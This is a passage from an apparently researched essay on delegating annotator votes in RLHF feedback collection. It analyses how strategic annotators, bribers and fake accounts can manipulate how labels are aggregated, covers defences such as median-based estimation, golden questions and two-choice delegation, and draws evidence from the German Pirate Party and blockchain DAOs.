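A platform should therefore show factual scores and similarity of views separately. It could also check how well delegation works using the method of Berinsky and colleagues. An annotator who delegates 1,000 comparisons could still judge a random 50 of them, without seeing the delegate's choices. Where the correct answer is known, pooling these checks over many annotators would show whether votes are moving to better judges. On contested comparisons, the checks would show how often the delegate chooses as the delegator would have. For one annotator, this agreement rate would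 have a standard error of about six percentage points, small enough to reveal a badly chosen delegate but too large to choose between two good ones.

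## Annotators who act strategically

Participants in the delegation experiments had little reason to cheat, because nobody gained from a wrong answer, but annotators may well have one. Some may care how the finished model handles a political question, and others may want to earn their pay with as little work as possible. They can act on these motives by choosing a convenient delegate, giving false labels to steer the model, or judging carelessly.

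### What the liquid democracy game leaves out

The liquid democracy game of Noel and colleagues covers only the choice of delegate. Annotator i's utility u_ij depends only on i's final delegate j, not on which label the delegate gives, which output wins or how many votes anyone holds. Annotators in the game can avoid a tedious task by delegating it, but can't judge falsely or carelessly.

The welfare guarantees therefore depend on delegates judging as their delegators expect. Under the greedy rule, Chen is guaranteed a quarter of the utility that Chen would get from an honest Emil, but may get less than that if Emil starts giving false labels to win an argument.

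The omission does little harm in a single majority vote between two outputs, where a false label can only hurt the output the annotator prefers. As Bloembergen and colleagues point out, honesty is then a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other annotators do. False labels become useful when one label affects several decisions, as it does in reward model training.

### How false labels move a reward model

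In the earlier example of Borda scores, three annotators ranked the outputs A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A. B won with 70 per cent against 60 for A. If two of the three who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, B's score falls to 50 and A wins. One of them acting alone can only produce a tie, but if another of the three has delegated to them, their false label has weight 2 and A wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, and cites this implicit Borda count as a reason to misreport.

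Annotators can also exaggerate their preferences. Someone who mildly prefers short answers might choose the shorter one in 60 per cent of similar pairs if answering honestly, but could instead choose it every time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that pooled RLHF is vulnerable to this, because the trained model responds to the strength of the preferences that annotators report.

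Fitting a separate reward model for each annotator doesn't solve the problem. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines two methods that do this. One maximises the annotators' total reward, using cautious estimates, and the other maximises the reward of the worst-off annotator. Each annotator's score for an output is the sum of its features, such as brevity and warmth, weighted by how much the annotator values each one. In an example adapted from the paper's first, Ada values only brevity and Bo only warmth. Output A has 0.5 of each, while output B has 0.75 of brevity and no warmth.

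| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's true score | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Bo's true score | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Ada's score when pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after Ada's false labels | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If Ada pretends to dislike warmth, she gets output B, which raises her reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers Bo's to zero. A similar lie also works against the method that protects the worst-off annotator.

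The damage can be far greater. Suppose 99 annotators each care slightly about accuracy, Ada cares only about brevity and nobody cares about bullet points. Output A is accurate, while output B is inaccurate, slightly briefer and full of bullet points. If Ada claims to love bullet points as strongly as the method allows, her claim outweighs the 99 mild preferences and B wins. With the numbers Kleine Buening and colleagues use, total reward can fall from about 1 to 0.01, and Ada gains only that 0.01.

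This attack works only because each honest annotator's preference is 1/99 as strong as the one Ada claims. A developer could block it by rescaling everyone's preferences to the same overall strength, but this would discard information about who cares most. Ada's lie about warmth would still succeed after rescaling, by 0.53 to 0.5.

### The price of guaranteed honesty

A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by labelling dishonestly, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best total reward with k annotators. This limit is 20 per cent for five annotators and 1 per cent for 100, and more data doesn't raise it.

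The proof turns a training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. By this theorem, a strategyproof rule that can select any of three or more options must let one fixed voter decide. Suppose that voter is Ada, who slightly prefers output A to output B. If the other 99 annotators value B at nearly 1 and A at almost 0, choosing A yields a total value of about 1, while choosing B would yield nearly 100.

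Choosing one annotator at random to decide is also strategyproof, but the same limit applies. Suppose each of the 100 annotators has a different favourite output, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and they all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each of them. The random decider always picks their own favourite, for a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice would have given 99. These are worst cases, and a random decider serves annotators well if they mostly agree.

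Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by assuming that the model can adjust each feature independently, for example by becoming briefer without becoming colder. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works in four steps:

- It estimates from each annotator's own labels how much that annotator values each feature.
- It puts a margin of error around each estimate.
- It takes the median across annotators, separately for each feature.
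- It chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

Using a median limits what annotators can gain by exaggerating. If Ada values warnings more than the median annotator does, overstating how much she values them leaves the median unchanged, and understating it can only move the median further from her view. With exact estimates the method is strategyproof, meaning no annotator can gain by lying. With n comparisons per annotator and d features, the most anyone can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve the maximum gain.

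However, the method needs a lot of data. One part of its possible loss of welfare grows in proportion to k/√n, where k is the number of annotators and n is the number of comparisons each one makes. A pool ten times as large therefore needs a hundred times as many comparisons from each annotator to keep that part constant. The proof that the method approaches the best total reward also relies on the median being close to the average, which isn't true when opinions are lopsided. If 60 annotators value warnings at −0.1 and 40 value them at +1, the median is −0.1 but the average is +0.34. The method would leave the warnings out, although including them would give a higher total.

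### A delegate with 30 votes

The theorems about the median method assume that each annotator has one vote. With delegation, the developer would have to count a final delegate's estimate once for every person the delegate represents, which makes the median much easier to move.

Suppose a pool of 100 annotators disagrees about how much the model should value safety warnings. Seventy of them judge for themselves.

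| Value placed on warnings | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of annotators | 15 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 15 |

The others are Ada and 29 annotators who are neutral about warnings (a value of 0). The next table shows the result if these 29 judge for themselves, leaving Ada with one vote, and the result if they all delegate to Ada.

| Value Ada reports | Median, Ada has 1 vote | Median, Ada has 30 votes | Average, Ada has 1 vote | Average, Ada has 30 votes |
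|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −1 | −0.02 | −0.6 |
| +2 | 0 | +1 | +0.02 | +0.6 |
| +10 | 0 | +1 | +0.1 | +3 |

Ada can't move the median with one vote, but with 30 she can move it to +1 or −1. The method pushes each feature as far as it can in the direction of the median's sign. If she moves it to +1, a model that hadn't been pushed to add warnings would now add as many as possible.

Ada still has no reason to exaggerate, since reporting +10 has the same effect as reporting +2. But she now has a strong reason to collect delegations. She could tell the 29 neutral annotators that she is neutral too, and then vote as she likes. A strategyproof way of combining labels doesn't prevent this, because the deception happens before anyone labels anything.

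### Buying and redirecting delegations

Outsiders can exploit the same concentration of votes. Suppose output A beats output B by 55 votes to 45. If everyone judges for themselves, a briber who wants B to win has to change six votes. If Ada holds all 55, the briber only has to bribe Ada. If 15 of those votes reach Ada through Chen, the briber can instead pay Chen to delegate to someone who prefers B, so B wins 60 to 40.

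*Controlling Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (Alouf-Heffetz, Inamdar and colleagues, 2024) studies how hard it is for a manipulator to find the cheapest set of delegations to redirect. The problem is NP-hard if voters can have several delegates, or if those who vote can approve several options. It is easy if each voter has one delegate and each ballot names one option. For each final delegate, the manipulator can then work along the delegation chains from the furthest followers inwards, recording the lowest price for every possible number of votes.

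*The Cost Perspective of Liquid Democracy* (Alouf-Heffetz and colleagues) studies a manipulator who tries to give a particular person the largest weight by adding or removing voters. *Who won?* (Bentert, Boehmer and colleagues, 2022) considers a briber who persuades delegators to take back their votes and cast them for a chosen option.

| Manipulator's method | Each voter names one delegate | Voters may name several |
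|---|---|---|
| Redirect delegations so that an option wins | Easy if each ballot names one option, otherwise NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Add or remove voters to give one person the most weight | Easy | NP-hard |
| Persuade delegators to vote directly for an option | Easy | Easy once the platform has picked the delegates |

A comparison of two outputs, in which each annotator names at most one delegate, is on the easy side in every row.

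Letting annotators name several delegates would make some of these problems NP-hard, but this would be weak protection. Bentert and colleagues describe hardness as a worst-case barrier against optimal manipulation, but a manipulator may face an easier case and can succeed without an optimal attack. Someone who pays to redirect eight delegations when six would have been enough still wins the vote. Small attacks are also easy to find by trial and error. In a pool of 50, there are only 19,600 ways to choose three delegations to redirect to an ally, and a computer can check them all quickly. For larger pools, a manipulator could use the same integer programming that would help a developer choose judges.

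A manipulator is more likely to fail for lack of information, because all these methods assume the manipulator knows who delegates to whom and how each final delegate will vote. A developer who has this information can use the fast methods defensively. Bentert and colleagues suggest measuring a result's robustness by the number of changes needed to overturn it. The developer could then collect more labels on any comparison that two or three delegators could reverse.

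### Fake accounts

A manipulator can also create fake accounts. In the 55 to 45 example, 11 fake accounts that delegate to a supporter of B would make B the winner. Fake accounts already threaten systems that collect comparisons from the public. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that about a thousand votes could alter Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, if the site had no defences.

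Delegation makes fake accounts easier to run. An ordinary fake annotator has to label items and may fail a quality check, but one that only delegates does no work and leaves no labels to check. Fake accounts can also receive delegations. *Effects of Vote Delegation in Blockchains* (2024) considers a system that passes delegated votes to randomly chosen accounts, where someone who creates enough accounts will capture nearly all of those votes. The paper's suggested defences include checking identities and closing registration before announcing the exact voting rules.

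Identity checks add little burden for paid annotators, since the employer has to know who they are anyway. The checks would be a bigger obstacle if members of the public could delegate their right to give feedback, because some people would stay away rather than show a passport. Counting delegations only from accounts that have labelled enough items would also keep out many fake accounts, but it would exclude people who have labelled few items, for whom delegation is most useful.

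Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, accept that some fake voters will get through and add virtual votes for the status quo. In one of their examples, two fake voters support a change and three genuine voters oppose it, but only one of the three votes, so the change passes by two to one. Adding two virtual votes for the status quo defeats it by three to two. This also makes it harder for genuine voters to change anything. A developer could treat the current model's behaviour as the status quo, but that would entrench whatever the previous round of training got wrong.

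Delegation by genuine voters helps in their model. When inactive voters delegate to the active voter with the nearest views, the method protects well without blocking change, even if few people are active.

### When judging takes effort

Most careless annotators probably want to save time, not steer the model. In a model by Bloembergen and colleagues, judging can take effort and delegating is free. They prove that a stable pattern of delegation exists if each person has a definite right answer, even if that answer differs from person to person. One also exists if people are unsure whether they share the same right answer, provided that judging takes no effort and these uncertainties are independent. They leave open what happens with both effort and uncertainty.

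As in the pharmacist example, a stable pattern can leave everyone relying on a less accurate judge, and the difference in accuracy can be very large. Suppose Ada is right 52 per cent of the time without any effort. Everyone else would always be right, but only with an effort of 0.49, so judging is worth 0.51 to them. Delegating to Ada is worth 0.52, so they all delegate, and the whole group relies on someone barely better than a coin toss. If one of the others judged, the rest could delegate to that person and always be right, but nobody does, because each of them does slightly better by delegating to Ada.

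The researchers also simulated 250 voters with an average accuracy of 75 per cent, an average effort of 0.025 and the same right answer for all. When voters took turns choosing, every simulation settled on one final delegate, who was right about 89 per cent of the time. That is more accurate than the average voter but less accurate than a majority vote of all 250, which would almost never have been wrong. When everyone chose at the same time, up to half the voters ended up in delegation cycles.

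### What changes when annotators earn money per label

Paying for each label makes judging more attractive. In the simulated groups, a typical voter gets 0.75 − 0.025 = 0.725 from judging and 0.89 from delegating to the best judge, so they would judge if the pay were worth more than 0.165 to them. If it were worth 0.1, only the roughly one in ten people who are right at least 81.5 per cent of the time would judge. A moderate rate could therefore select the better judges without testing, although everyone else would still delegate to the single best one.

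Delegative voting relies on annotators judging carefully when they don't delegate. Suppose a label pays 10 cents, a careful judgement takes a minute and a random click takes five seconds. Careful work then earns $6 an hour and random clicking earns $72. Annotators who don't care about the result have no reason to delegate either, because they would lose the payment they could get by clicking at random.

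Paying annotators for delegated items too would remove that problem, but they could then delegate everything and still collect the money. Paying delegates in proportion to their weight would compensate them for responsibility, not for extra work, because a label takes the same time with weight 30 as with weight 1. It would also give them a financial reason to recruit followers. The safest of these arrangements is probably to pay delegates by the hour, pay delegators nothing for the items they pass on, and check the quality of the work.

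### Spot checks and pay for accuracy

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that can't observe its annotators' effort and pays them a base wage, plus a bonus if they do well enough on hidden test items, or "golden questions". Suppose the bonus requires nine correct answers out of ten. A careful annotator who is right 95 per cent of the time has a 91 per cent chance of passing. Someone equally able who reads only half the items and guesses the rest has a 19 per cent chance, and someone who always guesses has a 1 per cent chance.

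Adding checks helps less than ordinary statistics suggests, because annotators adjust their effort to the test. Liu and colleagues prove that the company's loss from being unable to observe annotators' effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. As a rough guide, going from 10 checks to 100 reduces the loss by a factor of about 4.5.

Delegation makes those checks easier because fewer people need them. A developer who can run 1,000 checks can give 100 annotators ten each, but if only ten delegates judge for all of them, each delegate can get 100. The developer should also check delegates with more weight more often, since a careless label from Ada counts 30 times.

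Golden questions should look like ordinary items and have nearly certain answers. In experiments on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, Liu and colleagues found that such questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which tell people to give a particular answer. But an annotator who reads everything carefully and lies only about abortion will pass all such checks.

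Adding contested items to the checks would penalise honest disagreement. Coyne says OpenAI also scored applicants' written answers to sensitive prompts, which suits annotators who are supposed to extend the designers' views but not annotators with authority of their own. Removing annotators for inconsistency can also change the outcome. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. If a removed annotator is a delegate, everyone who delegated to them loses their vote too.

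Unpaid users are harder to check, because the developer has no contract with them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing them answers from two models, one known to be better, and trusting users more if they tend to prefer the better model's answers. This method again favours people who share the developer's idea of "better".

Some payment schemes can reward honesty even when the correct answer isn't known. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions output agreement, which pays annotators for matching each other, and the Bayesian truth serum, which also asks them to predict what others will say and pays more for answers that are more common than predicted. Both depend on annotators judging independently. If delegation makes Ada's label count 30 times, an annotator can earn more by guessing what Ada will say than by reading the outputs, so the developer should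 count each final delegate only once when calculating these payments.

### Caps and secrecy

A cap on weight limits what any one delegate can do. In the example about warnings, a cap of 19 would have kept the median at 0, provided that the 11 annotators above the cap judged for themselves, which they had hoped to avoid. Ada could also get round the cap by sending half her followers to an ally, and the developer couldn't easily tell collusion from honest agreement. Alouf-Heffetz and colleagues show in *The Cost Perspective of Liquid Democracy* that a planner can quickly find the lowest-cost way to enforce a cap if each voter names at most one delegate. If voters may name two or more, the problem is NP-hard for any cap of four or higher. However, limiting voters to one delegate also makes manipulation easy to plan.

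Keeping delegations secret denies manipulators information. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* describes a system in which voters encrypt their delegations and nobody can read them until the count. Popular delegates can't prove how popular they are, and a briber can't confirm a purchase before the deadline. A coerced voter can submit the required delegation, show proof of it and then replace it, because only the last submission counts. This fails if the coercer can insist on a single submission, since everyone can see how often each account submits.

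After the count, the design makes all delegations and ballots public so that anyone can verify the result. An annotator whose manager reads the ballots a day later may not feel much safer. A developer could keep the delegations and ballots secret permanently, but annotators would then have to trust the developer's count. Secrecy also conflicts with the right of recall. The partly open ballot that Voorbergen suggests would give followers time before training to check their delegate's labels and override them, but a briber could use that time too.

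## Unequal annotators and concentrated weight

A heavily weighted delegate is an obvious target for bribery, but the weight can distort training even when everyone judges honestly. How much it does so depends on the delegate's skill, whose views the delegate shares, and how many other judges remain.

### The best weights for unequal skill

Suppose a comparison has a correct answer, either output is equally likely to be the right one, and annotators make independent mistakes. A label from someone who is right with probability p then multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen output by p/(1 − p). Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the most accurate method gives each label a weight of

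log(p/(1 − p))

and picks the output with the larger total. Nitzan and Paroush published this rule in 1982. With natural logarithms, an annotator who is right 60 per cent of the time has a weight of 0.41, and one who is right 80 per cent of the time has 1.39. At 50 per cent the weight is 0. At 40 per cent it is −0.41, so the label counts as evidence for the other output.

Under delegation, an annotator's weight is instead the number of people whose votes they cast, including their own. The table compares an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time with ten colleagues who are each right 60 per cent of the time. It gives the expert's weight relative to that of one colleague.

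| How the group decides | Expert's weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone judges, equal weights | 1 | 79.4% |
| Two colleagues delegate to the expert | 3 | 82.3% |
| Four delegate | 5 | 80.6% |
| Five or more delegate | 6 or more | 80.0% |
| Everyone judges, log-odds weights | 3.4 | 83.3% |

Two delegations happen to bring the expert close to the ideal weight and achieve most of the possible gain with nine judgements instead of eleven. But nothing limits the expert to two delegations. The ideal weight depends only on accuracy, so it would still be 3.4 in a pool of 101, where a well-known expert might easily attract thirty delegations.

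Delegation also gives different weights to judges who are equally good. Armstrong and colleagues rely on a 1983 result by Grofman, Owen and Feld that equally skilled judges should have equal weight. If one pharmacist has twenty followers and an equally accurate one has two, the difference in their weights reflects only how well known they are. A delegated vote never counts negatively, so delegation can't make use of a judge who is reliably wrong.

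The formula needs good estimates of p, especially when p is near 0 or 1. An annotator who answers 20 out of 20 test questions correctly would get an infinite weight. A common precaution is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, which lowers the estimate to 21 out of 22 and the weight to 3.04.

### Estimating skill without an answer key

Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate reliability when nobody knows the correct answers. Their example was a group of anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients. Applied to annotators, the method works like this:

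- Treat the majority's choice as the provisional answer to each item.
- Estimate how often each annotator gives each label when a given answer is the provisional one.
- Use these estimates to recalculate how probable each answer is, so that reliable annotators count for more.
- Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

If each annotator is equally reliable whichever output is correct, the third step uses the log-odds weights.

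A developer can estimate annotators' accuracy without knowing the right answers by measuring how often they agree with each other. Let a = 2p − 1 be the advantage over a coin toss of an annotator with accuracy p. If two annotators make independent mistakes, they agree with probability (1 + a₁a₂)/2. Suppose Ada and Bo agree on 74 per cent of items, Ada and Chen on 58 per cent, and Bo and Chen on 56 per cent. The products of their advantages are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Ada's advantage squared is 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so her advantage is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90 per cent. The same calculation gives 80 per cent for Bo and 60 per cent for Chen. Accuracies of 10, 20 and 40 per cent would produce the same agreement rates, so the developer also has to assume that annotators are mostly better than chance.

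This calculation fails if the developer records a delegate's label under each follower's name. Ada and two of her followers would agree on every item, so all three products would be 1 and the formula would put their accuracy at 100 per cent, however careless Ada was. The developer should therefore estimate reliability from items that people labelled themselves.

A more serious failure occurs when annotators disagree about values. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators share one moral outlook and 30 share another. Half of the items are factual, and everyone is right on 90 per cent of them. The other half are moral, and everyone picks the output that fits their own outlook 90 per cent of the time. On the moral items the larger group nearly always has the majority, so the method treats its view as the correct answer. It then estimates that the larger group is right 90 per cent of the time and the smaller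 group (90 + 10)/2 = 50 per cent of the time. It therefore gives the smaller group a weight of 0, which discards their labels even on factual items, where they are as reliable as anyone. If the developer ran the method on the moral items alone, it would estimate the smaller group's accuracy at 10 per cent and treat each of their labels as evidence for the other output.

A developer can avoid this by estimating reliability only on factual items. For moral items, it could show annotators some comparisons twice. People who apply their own outlook 90 per cent of the time would repeat their choice on 82 per cent of these items, whichever group they belong to, while people who guess would repeat it on 50 per cent. The developer could use this consistency to judge how carefully people answer, but not to decide whose values should count.

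### How the annotators' social group changes the model

The smaller group's labels matter only if they would have led to a different model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI-26) tested this with 1,095 participants from the United States and Germany. Each participant scored five responses to prompts about gender, each on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The responses came from a model without safety filtering, so that some would be offensive.

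Men rated the responses 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe differences in the odds of a higher rating rather than in the scores themselves.

The researchers then trained seven language models separately on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was about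 the same. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's.

These differences are modest but consistent across the seven models. Their direction is harder to interpret because another language model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring. It agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time, but "more emotionally aware" here means more aware by its standard. Conservative participants had seen more emotional awareness in the original responses than liberals had, so they might also have scored the trained models differently.

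Sharing a social group is a weak basis for choosing a delegate. In toxicity ratings, agreement within each group ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A woman who delegates to another woman because they are both women may often get a rating she would not have given.

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of dealing with disagreement. On average, three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85 per cent of cases.

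| Ratings used for training | Reduction in the toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each response | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

If everyone who would have rated a response delegates to the same colleague, training uses one person's rating, as in the fourth row. Keeping every rating also provides about three times as many training examples. But averaging leaves one rating per response and did nearly as well, so the extra examples can't be the main reason a majority vote did worse. More likely, a majority vote did worse because it removes the information that some people found a response much more offensive than others did.

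### Whether delegation helps a scarce group

Suppose a group makes up 30 per cent of an AI model's users but only ten of the 100 annotators. Delegation can change who casts those ten votes, but it can't add the twenty more that the group would need to match its share of users.

Delegation can make the group's ten votes count on more items. If the developer sends each comparison to three annotators at random, only 27 per cent of comparisons reach anyone in the group. If everyone has a delegate and the delegates judge every item, the group has a tenth of the weight on each item. Other annotators may also delegate to its members on subjects that the group knows best. For example, someone who doesn't speak a dialect has good reason to let a speaker judge whether a phrase in it is rude.

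Both advantages depend on who is in the pool. A group of ten has few candidates for delegate, and perhaps none who understands both medicine and the group's concerns about it. The greedy rule's guarantee does little for people who have no good delegate to choose, and the other 90 annotators can outvote the ten even if their delegate represents them perfectly.

The developer could count each of the ten annotators almost four times, which would raise the group from 10 to 30 per cent of the total weight and match its share of users. The judgements would still lack variety, since those of ten people would stand in for those of thirty. Drawing a representative sample at the start would avoid the problem.

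### The effective number of judges

Reweighting and delegation both leave the group relying on fewer independent judgements than its total weight suggests. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective number of judges,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is each judge's weight. With equal weights, this is simply the number of judges. If one delegate has a weight of 55 and nine others have a weight of 5 each, the total is 100 and the sum of squares is 55² + 9 × 5² = 3,250. The effective number is 10,000/3,250, or about three, although ten people judge on behalf of 100.

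The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If judges are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, the share of weight behind the correct answer varies as much as it would among that many equally weighted judges. If each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, the share has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points with 100 equally weighted judges and 28 points with the ten delegates. A developer who used the delegates' share to estimate how strongly annotators favour an output would therefore often be badly wrong.

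| Pool | Judges | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 101 annotators, all judging | 101 | 101 |
| Ten of the 101 delegate to one expert | 91 | 48 |
| Thirty of the 101 delegate to one expert | 71 | 10 |
| 100 annotators, ten of them reweighted from 10% to 30% of the total | 100 | 69 |
| The same, after the ten delegate to one member | 91 | 10 |

The last two rows show how badly the two kinds of unequal weight can combine. Reweighting alone reduces the pool's effective size by about a third. If the ten then choose a single delegate, that person has 30 per cent of the total weight, and the effective size falls to about a tenth of the pool.

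The measure can overstate how many judges matter in a majority vote. The delegate with a weight of 55 out of 100 decides every vote alone, so only one judge matters, not three. The measure can also understate the number. With weights of 4, 4 and 1, any two judges form a majority, so all three have equal power although the effective number is 2.5. A developer should therefore also look at the largest weight.

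### Super-voters in the German Pirate Party

The best record of how weight builds up in a real delegative vote comes from the German Pirate Party. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis et al., 2015) analysed daily copies of the party's LiquidFeedback database from August 2010 to November 2013. Most voters received no delegations, while a few "super-voters" received many. Only 38 people ever voted with more than 100 delegations. Over time, delegations became more unequally distributed and mutual delegation became less common. The network came to look more like ordinary members delegating to a few prominent ones than like friends delegating to each other.

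The super-voters changed fewer results than their weight would suggest. When Kling and colleagues removed all delegated votes, 84.9 per cent of outcomes stayed the same. Powerful delegates also overturned results in only about a third of the votes where they could have, and they sided with the majority more often than ordinary members did. But removing the delegated votes doesn't show how the delegators would have voted themselves, so the comparison can't establish that the outcomes reflected what members wanted.

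Kling and colleagues conclude that shared political views were not the main reason members delegated their votes. Before delegating, members had agreed with their future delegate on 61 per cent of the proposals that both had voted on, while two members picked at random agreed on 51 per cent. If annotators chose delegates in the same way, their delegates would represent them only slightly better than randomly chosen annotators would on contested questions.

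Kling and colleagues attribute the super-voters' restraint to careful choice of delegates, public ballots and the threat of losing delegations overnight. They suspect that a delegate whose single vote could defeat a proposal feels pressure not to cast it. An annotator whose labels nobody sees would not feel that pressure. Despite the super-voters' restraint, party members questioned whether the system was democratic, and many stopped using it.

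### Delegation in blockchain organisations

More recent evidence comes from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members govern blockchain software by voting with tokens that they can buy and sell. In the video *Liquid Democracy*, Andrew Hall (2025) describes a study of 18 DAOs with over 250,000 voters and more than 1,700 proposals. Holders delegated only 17 per cent of voting power, and delegates voted only about 33 per cent of the time. However, delegates with a record of regular voting attracted more delegations, and programmes that gave holders easy access to information about delegates' positions and records raised the rate of delegation by roughly a quarter.

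Delegated power in these organisations is highly concentrated. In *Fairness in Token Delegation*, Messias and Ide (2025) examined records up to June 2025 and found that one delegate held more than half of all delegated power at Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which sells readable names for blockchain addresses. At Uniswap, a token exchange, 16 delegates together held half, and at Compound, a lending service, 13 did. According to *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024), the top 50 of Compound's 4,186 delegate accounts held 99 per cent of its delegated tokens.

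Much of this concentration reflects wealth, because a holder with a million tokens has a million votes. For a pool of annotators with one vote each, a better measure is the number of accounts that choose each delegate. ENS is less concentrated by this measure. Its most popular delegate had 6,614 delegators, about 6 per cent of all delegations, and it took the top 21 delegates to reach half. That is still a small group among more than 100,000 accounts, but no single delegate dominates.

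Messias and Ide partly blame the website where many holders choose delegates, because by default it lists those with the most voting power first. They did not test other orders, but an annotation platform could easily list delegates in random order.

Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, compared delegated with direct voting power in 48 DAOs. In a fifth of them, the ten largest delegated voters' share of voting power exceeded that of the ten largest direct voters by more than 5 percentage points. At Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, the gap was 19.5 points. In about 40 per cent of the DAOs that allow delegation, the difference was negligible because few holders delegated. Delegation reduced concentration only at 0x Protocol, which was also the only DAO that let an account divide its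 votes among several delegates. A single case can't show that this rule was the cause.

Delegations in these DAOs are not transitive, so a vote moves only one step. The concentration therefore comes from many people choosing the same few delegates directly, not from long chains of delegation.

### Letting people name several delegates

Annotators who would accept either of two colleagues as their delegate could name both and let the platform choose. Gölz, Kahng and colleagues propose this in *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* to make the largest weight as small as possible. In the example with weights of 55 and 5, suppose 45 of the heavy delegate's 54 followers had also named one of the other nine delegates, five for each. The platform could move those 45, giving all ten delegates a weight of 10. The effective number of judges would rise from three to ten, and every follower would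 still have a delegate they had named.

Even if nobody names more than two possible delegates, it is NP-hard to keep the largest weight within a factor of ½ log₂ m of its minimum, where m is the number of people who vote (the judges). For 100 judges, this factor is 3.3. A fast algorithm guarantees a factor of 1 + ln m, or 5.6 for 100 judges. It models delegation as a flow of votes towards the judges, and first solves an easier version in which people can split the votes they hold between delegates. It then rounds the solution so that each person passes all their votes to one delegate.

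Letting delegators name a second person can bring a very large gain. Gölz and colleagues model a platform that people join one at a time. Each newcomer delegates with probability d and otherwise votes. Delegators name people at random from the earlier arrivals.

If each person who delegates names one other person, early arrivals gather many direct and indirect followers, and each new follower makes the next newcomer more likely to join them. The first voter's expected weight grows in proportion to t^d, where t is the number of people and d is the probability that a newcomer delegates. With d = ½ and 10,000 people, the first voter can expect about 113 votes.

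If each newcomer who delegates names two people, and the platform passes the vote to whichever of the two final delegates currently has less weight, the largest weight grows only like log₂(ln t) plus a constant, where t is the number of people. The value of log₂(ln t) is about 3.2 for 10,000 people and 3.8 for a million. Computer scientists call this effect the power of two choices. A delegate can become very heavy only if newcomers keep naming two heavy delegates at once, which is rare while there are few heavy delegates.

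In simulations with up to 5,000 people, the advantage remained when newcomers preferred delegates who were already popular, as long as that preference was moderate. A third name added little, and the method still helped when only some delegators gave a second name. Two conditions mattered more:

- The platform has to choose the lighter delegate. Choosing between the two names at random was about as bad as asking for one.
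- People have to name different delegates. When the simulated preference for popular delegates was very strong, 99 per cent of delegators named the same person twice, and the benefit disappeared.

A platform can easily reject duplicate names, but it can't stop everyone from naming the same two celebrities. Gölz and colleagues had no real data to test this, because the Pirate Party's privacy officer could not share the party's records.

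The method also treats a delegator's two choices as equally good. If Chen's utility is 0.9 with Emil and 0.6 with Dara, the platform may send Chen's vote to Dara to even out the weights. *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations* lets people rank their choices, as an experiment at Google did, but the platform then has less freedom to spread votes. On factual questions, ignoring the ranking should do little harm if both delegates are competent, because equally skilled judges should have equal weight. On moral questions, annotators should name a second delegate only if they would accept that person.

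Gölz and colleagues prefer this voluntary approach to a cap on weight, because followers of a capped delegate could get around the cap by copying that person's ballot. They also considered dividing each person's vote among several delegates. This is easier to compute, but in their simulations it hardly reduced the largest weight any further, and delegators would no longer have one person to hold responsible.

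### Letting votes fade with distance

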